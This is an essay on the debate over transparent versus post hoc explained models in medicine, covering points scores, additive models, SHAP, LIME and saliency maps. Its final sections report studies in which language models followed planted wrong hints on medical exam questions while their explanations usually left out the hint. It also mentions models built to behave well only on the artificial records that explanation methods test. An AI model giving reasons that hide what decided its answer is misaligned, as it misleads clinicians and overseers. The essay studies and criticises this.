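Rudin argues that a transparent model lets people see what information it leaves out, so they can allow for it themselves. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. A judge who cannot see the formula may not know that anything is missing. Similarly, a doctor who has just seen a worrying scan needs to know whether the predicted risk already includes it.

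Another argument is that a model with fewer inputs leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% for a score with five inputs. Hospital software can copy many inputs from the patient's record, which weakens this argument, though records contain errors too.

### Building a points score

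A points score assigns a whole number of points to each finding, and the user adds them up and looks up the total. Doctors have developed hundreds of these scores. Intensive care units use APACHE II and SOFA, for example, which turn measurements such as creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, into points for how ill a patient is. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) write in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that clinicians rely on such scores because they are quick and consistent under pressure.

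In the kidney model from the first section, logistic regression without the interaction term gives hypertension a weight of 0.62 and insulin a weight of 0.76. These weights are close enough for a developer to give each factor one point.

| Points | Patients | Kidney disease within five years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Anyone can use this table without a calculator, but patients with only hypertension (16%) and patients who only take insulin (18%) now get the same prediction, and the AUC falls from 0.629 to 0.624.

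Rounding works less well with many inputs, and Rudin warns that scores made this way tend to be inaccurate. An alternative is to search directly for the best whole numbers. The RiskSLIM algorithm looks for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average logistic loss + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

The logistic loss for a patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome, so minimising the first term alone would again be maximum likelihood. λ is the penalty for each input, so the algorithm keeps an input only if it lowers the average loss by more than λ.

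The search is hard because 20 candidate inputs allow 21²⁰ possible scores, or about 10²⁶, and the algorithm has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Doctors also attempt this search by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding items for what became the World Health Organization's screening scale for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in adults, and RiskSLIM helped.

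### Reading an additive model

A points score has to cut age or blood pressure into ranges. A generalised additive model draws a curve for each instead:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f converts one input's value into an amount of log-odds. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also allow some terms that depend on two inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Their software fits the single curves first, ranks every pair by how much it would improve the fit, and uses held-out data to choose how many of the top pairs to keep. Their model of deaths from pneumonia has 46 inputs and keeps 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it has 56 terms to read.

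The software shifts every curve so that it averages zero across patients. About one patient in ten died, so the intercept β₀ is about −2.2. Age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at 86, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. An 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other terms are all zero, has a log-odds of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a log-odds of −1.47, or a 19% risk.

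The curves can also show faults in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, with high risk at both ends and almost no variation between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range. In the dataset, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, a code for "normal or not measured".

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for transparency comes from a mid-1990s study that Caruana and colleagues recount. The study compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

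The reason was a rule that another method in the study had learned from the data: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment apparently lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without that care.

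The researchers found the asthma pattern in a simple rule learner, not by inspecting the neural networks, and reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

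Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two problems the earlier study had not recognised. An expert can delete any of these terms or redraw it, for example so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero, deleting one leaves the model's overall level of predicted risk roughly unchanged.

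The model showed that asthmatic patients died less often than patients who were similar on the other inputs. It could not show why, since it had no input for intensive care. The intensive-care explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma and that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal mentions another possible explanation, that people with asthma seek care as soon as they notice symptoms.

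The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If intensive care saved these patients, using a low prediction to decide whether to admit them is dangerous. If they arrived earlier, with milder pneumonia, then some of the low risk was already there when the doctor had to decide, and a large positive score for asthma would overcorrect. The data are not enough to determine how large the score should be, because few asthmatic patients went without the extra care. This is the positivity problem from the previous section, and it affects transparent models as badly as opaque ones.

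Removing the asthma pattern would probably also make the model slightly worse at predicting deaths in the test patients, because the pattern holds for them too. Anyone who chose between the two versions by AUC would then pick the dangerous one. Caruana (2017) asked an audience whether a hypothetical model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 would be safe to use. He said no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

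However, experts can only correct the errors they notice, and they noticed asthma because the model showed it lowering the risk of death. Suppose asthma greatly increases that risk, and intensive care had removed most of the increase instead of reversing it. The curve would then have shown a small harmful effect, which looks reasonable, and asthmatic patients would still have received predictions far too low for deciding whom to send home. Deleting an input and refitting the model does not reliably fix the problem either, because the curve for chronic lung disease could then pick up part of the asthma pattern.

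### Treatment habits in the curves

In the asthma case the effect of treatment was misleading, but Lengerich and colleagues, including Caruana, use such effects to study how doctors treat patients.

Without treatment, the risk of death should rise smoothly as kidney function worsens. If doctors start an effective treatment whenever a laboratory value passes a round number, the curve of risk against that value will drop or turn downwards near that number. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which fits each curve with a small neural network, reports small drops in risk at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 and attributes them to treatments that doctors probably begin at those levels.

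Lengerich and colleagues automated the search and compared the results with recorded treatments. To test for a jump, their program replaces a step in the curve with a sloping line and measures how much worse the model fits the data. It identifies a peak where the curve stops rising and starts to fall, but it ignores dips because many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on either side.

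They applied this to three versions of MIMIC, a database covering three decades of intensive care at one American hospital. In the newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest for creatinine between 3 and 5 mg/dL and lower above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Risk also fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients with sodium above 155 died less often than those at 145, the top of the healthy range.

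Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the years, though one at 80 remained. The risk curves could help a hospital see where care may change abruptly for no biological reason, even though none of them estimates the effect of a treatment.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from the treatment that the sickest patients receive. The curve is weak evidence for that. A patient with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years and be stable, while a patient with a reading of 4 may have kidneys that are failing now. These patients could have different risks even with the same treatment. Lengerich and colleagues accept that establishing a causal link would take prospective studies.

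Regression discontinuity can get closer to a causal answer from the same thresholds. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes guidance to order a CT scan of the lung arteries when D-dimer is above 500 ng/mL. Patients just above and just below this cut-off should be nearly alike, except that more of those above it get the scan, so a difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the scan. The researcher has to know the cut-off beforehand and check that nothing else changes there, and the answer applies only to patients near it. An additive model can suggest which cut-offs are worth studying this way.

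### How much accuracy transparency costs

The neural networks' lead of 0.09 in the 1990s looks like a high price for a readable model. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or creatinine. Caruana and colleagues' results support this for additive models. Besides the pneumonia data, they used a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

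| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Logistic regression performed worst on both tasks, so the choice of transparent model matters. It did worse partly because it used measurements cut into ranges, as points scores also do. The additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the logistic regression.

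Newer comparisons cover far more data, though most of it isn't medical. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both additive models and neural networks, on a total of 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to be more accurate on larger datasets and those with more inputs, but their advantage had narrowed over time. Additive models that match neural networks may still be less accurate than the best opaque models, because boosted decision trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. It adds that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

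*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, November 2026) tested a new additive model with interactions more stringently, on TALENT, a large collection of prediction tasks on tabular data. The model ranked in the top third against 29 rival methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories, though some opaque methods did better. The paper also compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on test data that differed from the training data, and reports that the additive structure helped. If that benefit holds for patient records, it would matter to hospitals, whose patients always differ somewhat from those in the training data.

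Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect good transparent models to exist. When data are limited, many quite different models usually predict almost equally well, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This argument is plausible and fits the near-ties in the table above, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular disease. Rudin also argues that comparing models on a fixed dataset understates the value of transparency. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions significantly.

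The argument for transparent models is much weaker for images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that the first studies in which machine learning matched medical experts at diagnosis from images all used deep neural networks, and thinks a regression or decision tree is unlikely to be an equal substitute. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, argue for interpretability by design but concede that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex data.

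Both papers therefore discuss hybrids, in which a neural network has some readable parts. Grote's example is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues that compares each suspicious region with typical examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared, so the readable parts' effect on performance is unknown. A doctor also cannot follow the whole calculation in such a model, because a network still computes the similarity.

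### Whether a less accurate model can help patients more

When a transparent model is less accurate than an opaque one, someone has to decide whether the transparency is worth the lost accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate predictions put patients at risk. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal.

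Hatherley and colleagues start from the fact that a prediction helps patients only if a clinician acts on it. Suppose an opaque model identifies 90 of every 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, and doctors act on 60% of its warnings, helping 54 patients. A transparent model that identifies only 80 would help 60 if doctors acted on 75% of its warnings. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the program opaque are especially prone to it.

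Hatherley and colleagues add that some doctors don't want maximum accuracy. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, so that they could judge those areas themselves. Hatherley and colleagues think that even an unreasonable preference for interpretable systems gives developers a reason to build them, because a model has no benefits if doctors refuse to use it. That is sensible advice for developers today, but it would no longer apply if doctors got used to opaque models.

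The argument shows that the less accurate model could be better for patients, but not how often that happens. The figures of 60% and 75% above are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate model because doctors understood it. They reasonably claim only that in many cases nobody can know in advance which model will help more. But that uncertainty applies equally to the transparent model, and doctors who act on more of its warnings will also act on more of its false ones.

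### How much a reader can follow

Grote favours models that are interpretable by design, but doubts several of the reasons people give for them. The claim that these models are as accurate as opaque ones is empirical, so a more accurate opaque model could refute it for any given task. Checking a model against medical knowledge works only where enough is known, and for many diseases nobody can say whether an association is causal or spurious. Grote also cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which suggest that people have trouble spotting errors even in quite simple interpretable models because there is too much information to take in.

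This last objection is the most damaging to the case for transparency, which depends on somebody noticing dangerous terms like the one for asthma. A doctor could read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues sort these terms by their contribution for each patient and print only the top six for three patients. Unlike a post hoc explanation, these are the actual numbers that the model adds up. But a doctor who sees only six of them can't inspect the whole calculation and could miss a dangerous term among the rest.

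Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the two-input terms in current additive models have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike therefore constrains each of these terms to the shape of a single smooth, lopsided hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted two-input terms, although there was still a trade-off between accuracy and the number of terms to inspect.

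A statistician knows roughly what a log-odds of 0.35 means, but many doctors would not, and specialists make mistakes too. For one patient in the readmission study, the top six terms were cancer drugs and related medicines that together added 1.54 to the log-odds. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms triple the odds of readmission, but adding 1.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^1.54, or about 4.7.

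## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

Deep neural networks are usually the most accurate models for medical images, but nobody can read one the way an expert reads the curves of an additive model. Researchers can still study a network from outside, by changing its inputs or measuring what affects its output. During the covid-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to recognise the disease in X-rays and scans. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe how DeGrave and colleagues used post hoc methods to show that some of these networks had learned shortcuts, relying on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the film. Such a network can do well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its data but fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

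Abgrall and colleagues also describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The association is real, but the predictions would go wrong if religious visits became more or less common. The main attraction of post hoc explanation is that researchers can keep an opaque model and still find weaknesses that a good AUC can hide, as they did in both cases.

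### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by imitating the opaque model in the neighbourhood of one patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the opaque model on each. It gives every copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the patient. Then it fits a simple model g, usually a linear equation with few inputs, by minimising

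Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the copies, π(z) is its weight, and f is the opaque model. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) stress that this kind of explanatory model is trained on the opaque model's predictions, not on what happened to the patients.

The kidney model from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. It predicts 30% for the patient with hypertension who takes insulin, and only three altered copies of the patient are possible, with predictions of 18%, 16% and 10%. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit gives hypertension 10 percentage points and insulin 12. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the fit matches the model's prediction for this patient more closely, and both numbers change.

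| Method | Hypertension | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a patient who has neither factor | 9 | 11 |
| LIME, each change halves the weight | 10 | 12 |
| LIME, each change cuts the weight to a tenth | 11.5 | 13.5 |

The methods give different results for a formula with four weights, even though each is working correctly, because the two factors interact and a linear fit cannot reproduce an interaction. LIME's first fit gives a risk of 7.3% for a patient with neither factor, whereas the model predicts 10%. The user also has to choose how fast LIME's weights shrink with distance from the patient, and the patient's record does not determine the right choice.

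Real models have too many inputs for the software to try every combination, so it draws copies at random, and two runs can explain the same prediction differently. Many copies are also unrealistic, such as a pregnant man of 80, and the opaque model's behaviour on them may have little relation to its behaviour on patients. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that detects artificial records and behaves well only on those. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that such attacks work on SHAP and repeat the advice to exclude unrealistic records from the calculation.

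### Heat maps for images

For an image, one number per input is one number per pixel, which software displays as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. The simplest saliency map uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the network's output f changes with the brightness xᵢ of pixel i. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes, but a doctor wants to know about large ones, such as whether the network would still report a tumour if a bright patch were absent. Suppose the output rises with the brightness of the patch up to some level and then stays flat. The gradient is then zero for a patch well above that level, even though the patch is the only reason for the output.

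Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer divides the picture into a coarse grid and contains many detectors, each of which responds to some pattern in each cell. Grad-CAM weights the detectors by how strongly the output depends on them, adds up their responses in every cell, and stretches the result over the picture.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with human experts at marking where the disease was. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six, so the choice of method affects which areas a doctor sees highlighted. All seven did significantly worse than the experts. The researchers suspect that stretching the maps to fit the X-rays is partly to blame. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*, the maps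 have 14 by 14 cells and the X-rays typically have 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers about 20,000 pixels.

This benchmark cannot distinguish bad maps from bad networks. A map that misses the tumour may be a poor description of a network that uses the tumour, or a good description of one that uses the letter "R". To tell which, researchers would have to cover the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes. A sensible-looking map is also weak evidence that the network has learned anything sensible. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) mentions a study in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

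Even a correct saliency map shows only which part of an image influenced the network's prediction. If it highlights part of a lung, the network may have responded to a tumour, an old scar or a tube that a doctor inserted.

### Misreading a SHAP value for age

Hospital records avoid that last problem because inputs such as age and cholesterol have a plain meaning, but the SHAP values for these inputs are still easy to misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to detect chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22 on the model's scoring scale, where a positive total means the model predicts disease. The doctor wants to know whether to trust the prediction, not whether age causes heart disease.

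Similar patients of about that age do not always get a similar value, though it seems natural to assume they do. Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of a patient and the 50 nearest neighbours in the data. In a random forest, neighbours of the same or nearly the same age had values on both sides of zero. With a different model, most patients around 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1, so the assumption was correct there. A doctor who sees only the −0.22 cannot tell which of these situations applies.

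Even stable SHAP values can mislead a doctor about how predicted risk changes with age. If a plot of them rises from −0.22 at age 43 to zero at 53, the doctor may wrongly conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53, or that predicted risk generally rises with age. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom the plotted SHAP values seem to rise with age, but the prediction falls when they increase only the patient's age.

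An invented model with two inputs shows how this happens. The inputs are age, split into two groups, and whether exercise gives the patient chest pain (angina). Each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the patients.

| Predicted risk | Age 43 | Age 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No angina | 10% | 30% |
| Angina | 50% | 46% |

The average prediction is 34%. For patients with angina, SHAP divides the prediction like this:

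| | Age 43 | Age 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 34 | 34 |
| Contribution of age | −1 | +1 |
| Contribution of angina | +17 | +11 |
| Prediction | 50 | 46 |

The contribution of age rises by 2 points, but the prediction falls by 4 because the contribution of angina drops by 6. SHAP calculates age's contribution partly from the effect of age in patients without angina, which is large and positive. A doctor who looks only at the plot for age would wrongly conclude that the prediction for this patient rises.

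In an additive model this cannot happen, because each SHAP value depends only on its own input and reproduces that input's curve. SHAP values are therefore easiest to read in models that are already easy to interpret without them. Günther and colleagues prove that an opaque model can be close to additive within a group of similar patients. Suppose that, for every input, knowing that input's value alone leaves an average variance of at most ε in its SHAP value. Then some additive model matches the opaque one in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs the bound is 100ε, so the remaining variance has to be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

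The proposed explanation card would show the doctor whether the plot is safe to read. The example card gives the model's classification of the patient as sick, with a score of 0.565. It then defines the group that the rest of the card covers: men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, cholesterol of 157 to 325, and other inputs within set ranges. For each input, the card plots the SHAP values in this group with a fitted line through them. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction that the software found by varying the input for every patient in the group. If the dotted lines in the plot for age stay close together, the card states that the values roughly reflect how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the doctor should not connect the plot with the prediction at all.

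This is a clear improvement on showing −0.22 alone, although Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work. A group that spans 33 years of age is also a loose definition of similar patients. The dotted lines come from rerunning the model with different ages, so a doctor who wonders what it would predict for this patient at 53 could enter 53 without needing a SHAP value. Babic and colleagues recommend giving users that option because people who can interact with an algorithm are more willing to accept its predictions.

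### Which objections survive

Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations give readers "ersatz understanding". The reasons come from a second algorithm and may not be the ones that produced the prediction, so a doctor may feel better informed without being so. They add that readers tend to turn such reasons into stories that fit what they already believe. An explanation that only approximates the model can also make the source of a mistake harder to find. They accept researchers using post hoc methods to generate hypotheses, but object to regulators making explanations a condition for selling a device.

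Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that literally false models often help people understand things, as idealised models do in physics. They argue that doctors need functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. They cite one experiment in which post hoc explanations improved this ability, and another in which saliency maps made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They also think critics apply a double standard, because doctors rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

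The reply shows that an approximation can be informative, but it also supplies a test that some explanations will fail. In the angina example, a doctor who used the plot for age to predict the model's output would do worse than one who guessed that age made no difference. The −1 and +1 in that plot follow exactly from the definition of SHAP, so "ersatz" is not quite the right complaint. The false understanding comes from what the reader infers from them. Babic and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to any explanation that nobody has checked as a guide to the model's output. Their point about investigating mistakes also stands, because an approximation that is good on average may be wrong in the case under investigation.

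In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize explanations of single predictions. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, post hoc methods can help people study a model in general, but a user often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and must rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If a method picks out body mass index and glucose in a health record, a clinician can consider whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. The clinician can also compare the explanation with other evidence, and might distrust a prediction if the model appears to have treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

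For images, Cinà and colleagues largely concede the point, and the covid-19 example doesn't count against it, because DeGrave and colleagues were investigating the networks, not deciding how to treat a patient. For health records, their answer works when a contribution is large. If a large contribution comes from a creatinine reading that the doctor knows is a laboratory error, the doctor has good reason to correct the reading and run the model again. A small contribution is much harder to use. In the angina example, age contributed only 1 point, yet changing it moved the prediction by 4 points in one group and by 20 in the other. The worrying laboratory result that seems to have been ignored may also affect the prediction more than its contribution suggests.

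Cinà and colleagues themselves advise using a simple transparent model whenever possible. They compare misread explanations to misread p-values, which scientists have addressed by training people rather than abandoning significance tests. Training would help with the misreadings of age, provided the software also gives doctors the information on the card. But even a trained doctor could not detect instability from a single SHAP value. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists instability, inconsistency between methods and limited fidelity among the failures of current techniques.

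Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also argue that an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision even if it does not give the model's actual reasons. They admit a difficulty in a footnote. If a manager turns down a proposal citing lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence, the stated reason is a good justification but a poor guide to the manager's behaviour, because the manager would still refuse if the money turned up.

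### The reasons that language models write

The same test applies to large language models such as ChatGPT, which answer clinical questions in prose and supply reasons without a second program. Even when the reasons come before the answer, they are an account of a calculation inside a network nobody can follow. A fluent account may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually led to the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reading the account cannot show whether it is faithful, because a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. To find out, someone has to remove the stated reason and see whether the answer changes.

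In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and tied each one to a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blacked out one step's evidence at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

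They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The comparison is weak because GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly, leaving only 8 to correct, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

The 10% is also hard to interpret. If a patient has two findings that each point clearly to the diagnosis, removing either one changes nothing, even if the model used both. For this reason, Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. Calculating Shapley values addresses this by removing inputs in every combination, but five steps would require 32 versions of each question.

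Their other main experiment, which gives clearer evidence, added a sentence to the question naming one option as the correct answer. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. Only the hint had changed, so the explanations that left it out omitted the deciding factor. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis while asking a model for a second opinion might influence it in a similar way, although the study tested only explicit hints.

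In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question. The answer changed for 23.3% of concepts overall, 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. The researchers call this difference a correctness paradox and suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

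A simpler explanation is that an easy question often contains several clues to the right answer, so deleting one makes little difference, while a model that is unsure may change its answer after any edit, or even without one. One of the six models gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an identical question. In all six, answers that varied more between runs were also more likely to change after a deletion, as one would expect if part of the 23.3% is noise. Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Different wording for the same finding may account for some of that gap. Even so, a doctor should not assume that two models that agree on an answer have confirmed each other's reasons.

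Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with the noise by collecting 50 answers to every version of a question. They had GPT-4o rewrite 30 MedQA questions with one fact removed at a time, and measured how much each removal shifted the distribution of answers. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of the shift and how often the explanations treated the fact as influential. A score of 1 would mean a perfect correlation, and 0 would mean none.

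| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now old, but they show that a perfect match is very unlikely. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's choice of long-term treatment more than any other fact, with an effect of 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, though they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

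Exam questions are shorter and tidier than patient records. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) sets out an audit for real records. The audit first checks that every value cited in the model's explanation is in the record. It then hides cited evidence and compares the effect on the prediction with the importance given in the explanation. It adapts two standard measures, which test how much the prediction changes without any of the cited evidence and how well that evidence supports the prediction on its own. Removing all the cited evidence together helps because, when two findings can substitute for each other, removing only one may barely change the prediction.

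A doctor has no time for such an audit and might instead ask the model what would have changed its answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examined this approach in matching patients to clinical trials and concluded that the reply does not reliably show where the model's decision would flip. It also tested a system with a formal decision boundary. When a predicted flip did not occur, the cause was mostly an error in rewriting the case or translating it into formal terms, and seldom a mismatch between the stated reason and the rule that decided the case.

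## The case for testing models instead of requiring interpretability

Checking whether an explanation is faithful takes experiments, and some critics of interpretability would rather put that effort into testing whether the predictions are right and whether patients do better when doctors have them. These critics see no need for doctors to understand a model that passes, and they don't think an explanation can make a failing model safe to use. Many also doubt that "interpretable" has a definite enough meaning for a regulator or a journal to require it.

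### What people want from interpretability

Lipton separates people's stated reasons for wanting interpretable models from the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable. He finds five reasons in the literature. People want to trust a model, learn about causes, know whether the model will work under new conditions, get more information than a prediction, and check that decisions are fair. In each case they want something that a score on test data does not measure.

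Interpretability can refer to several different properties. A person may be able to step through the whole calculation, which is the strict definition of transparency from the first section. Each input and weight may have a plain meaning. Mathematicians may be able to prove that training always arrives at the same weights. Post hoc explanations add text, pictures and similar past cases. A model can have some of these properties without the others, and gaining one can mean losing another. For example, in a project Lipton worked on with hospital time series, linear models came close to a neural network's performance only with heavily engineered inputs that no longer had a plain meaning.

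Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which property they mean. They can demonstrate transparency directly. If they offer a post hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and show evidence that it achieves it.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, is more sceptical, arguing that defining an interpretable model as one people can understand leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. An account of the inner workings may not justify anything. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper, reports that Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing about the firing of their neurons. Krishnan also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. There are often other ways to achieve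 these goals, and requiring interpretability rules them out in advance.

Both arguments apply to a claim such as "this model is interpretable because it uses known risk factors". Of Lipton's properties, the claim concerns only the meaning of the inputs. A neural network with a million weights can use blood pressure and smoking too, and nobody could step through it or say what any one weight means. The claim does even less for the five reasons:

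| Reason for wanting interpretability | What the use of known risk factors shows | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Little, because a model can weigh the right inputs badly | Compare predicted and observed risks in new patients |
| Causes | Little, because many known risk factors are markers | Run a trial, or adjust for confounders |
| New conditions | Little: asthma is a known danger in pneumonia, and models still learned that it was protective | Test the model in other hospitals and under other treatment habits |
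| More information | Little, because doctors already know the risk factors | Measure whether doctors decide better with the model |
| Fairness | Nothing, because a known risk factor can stand in for income or ethnicity | Compare the model's errors between groups |

The last column follows Krishnan's advice to discuss the ends directly, and its checks don't require interpreting the model.

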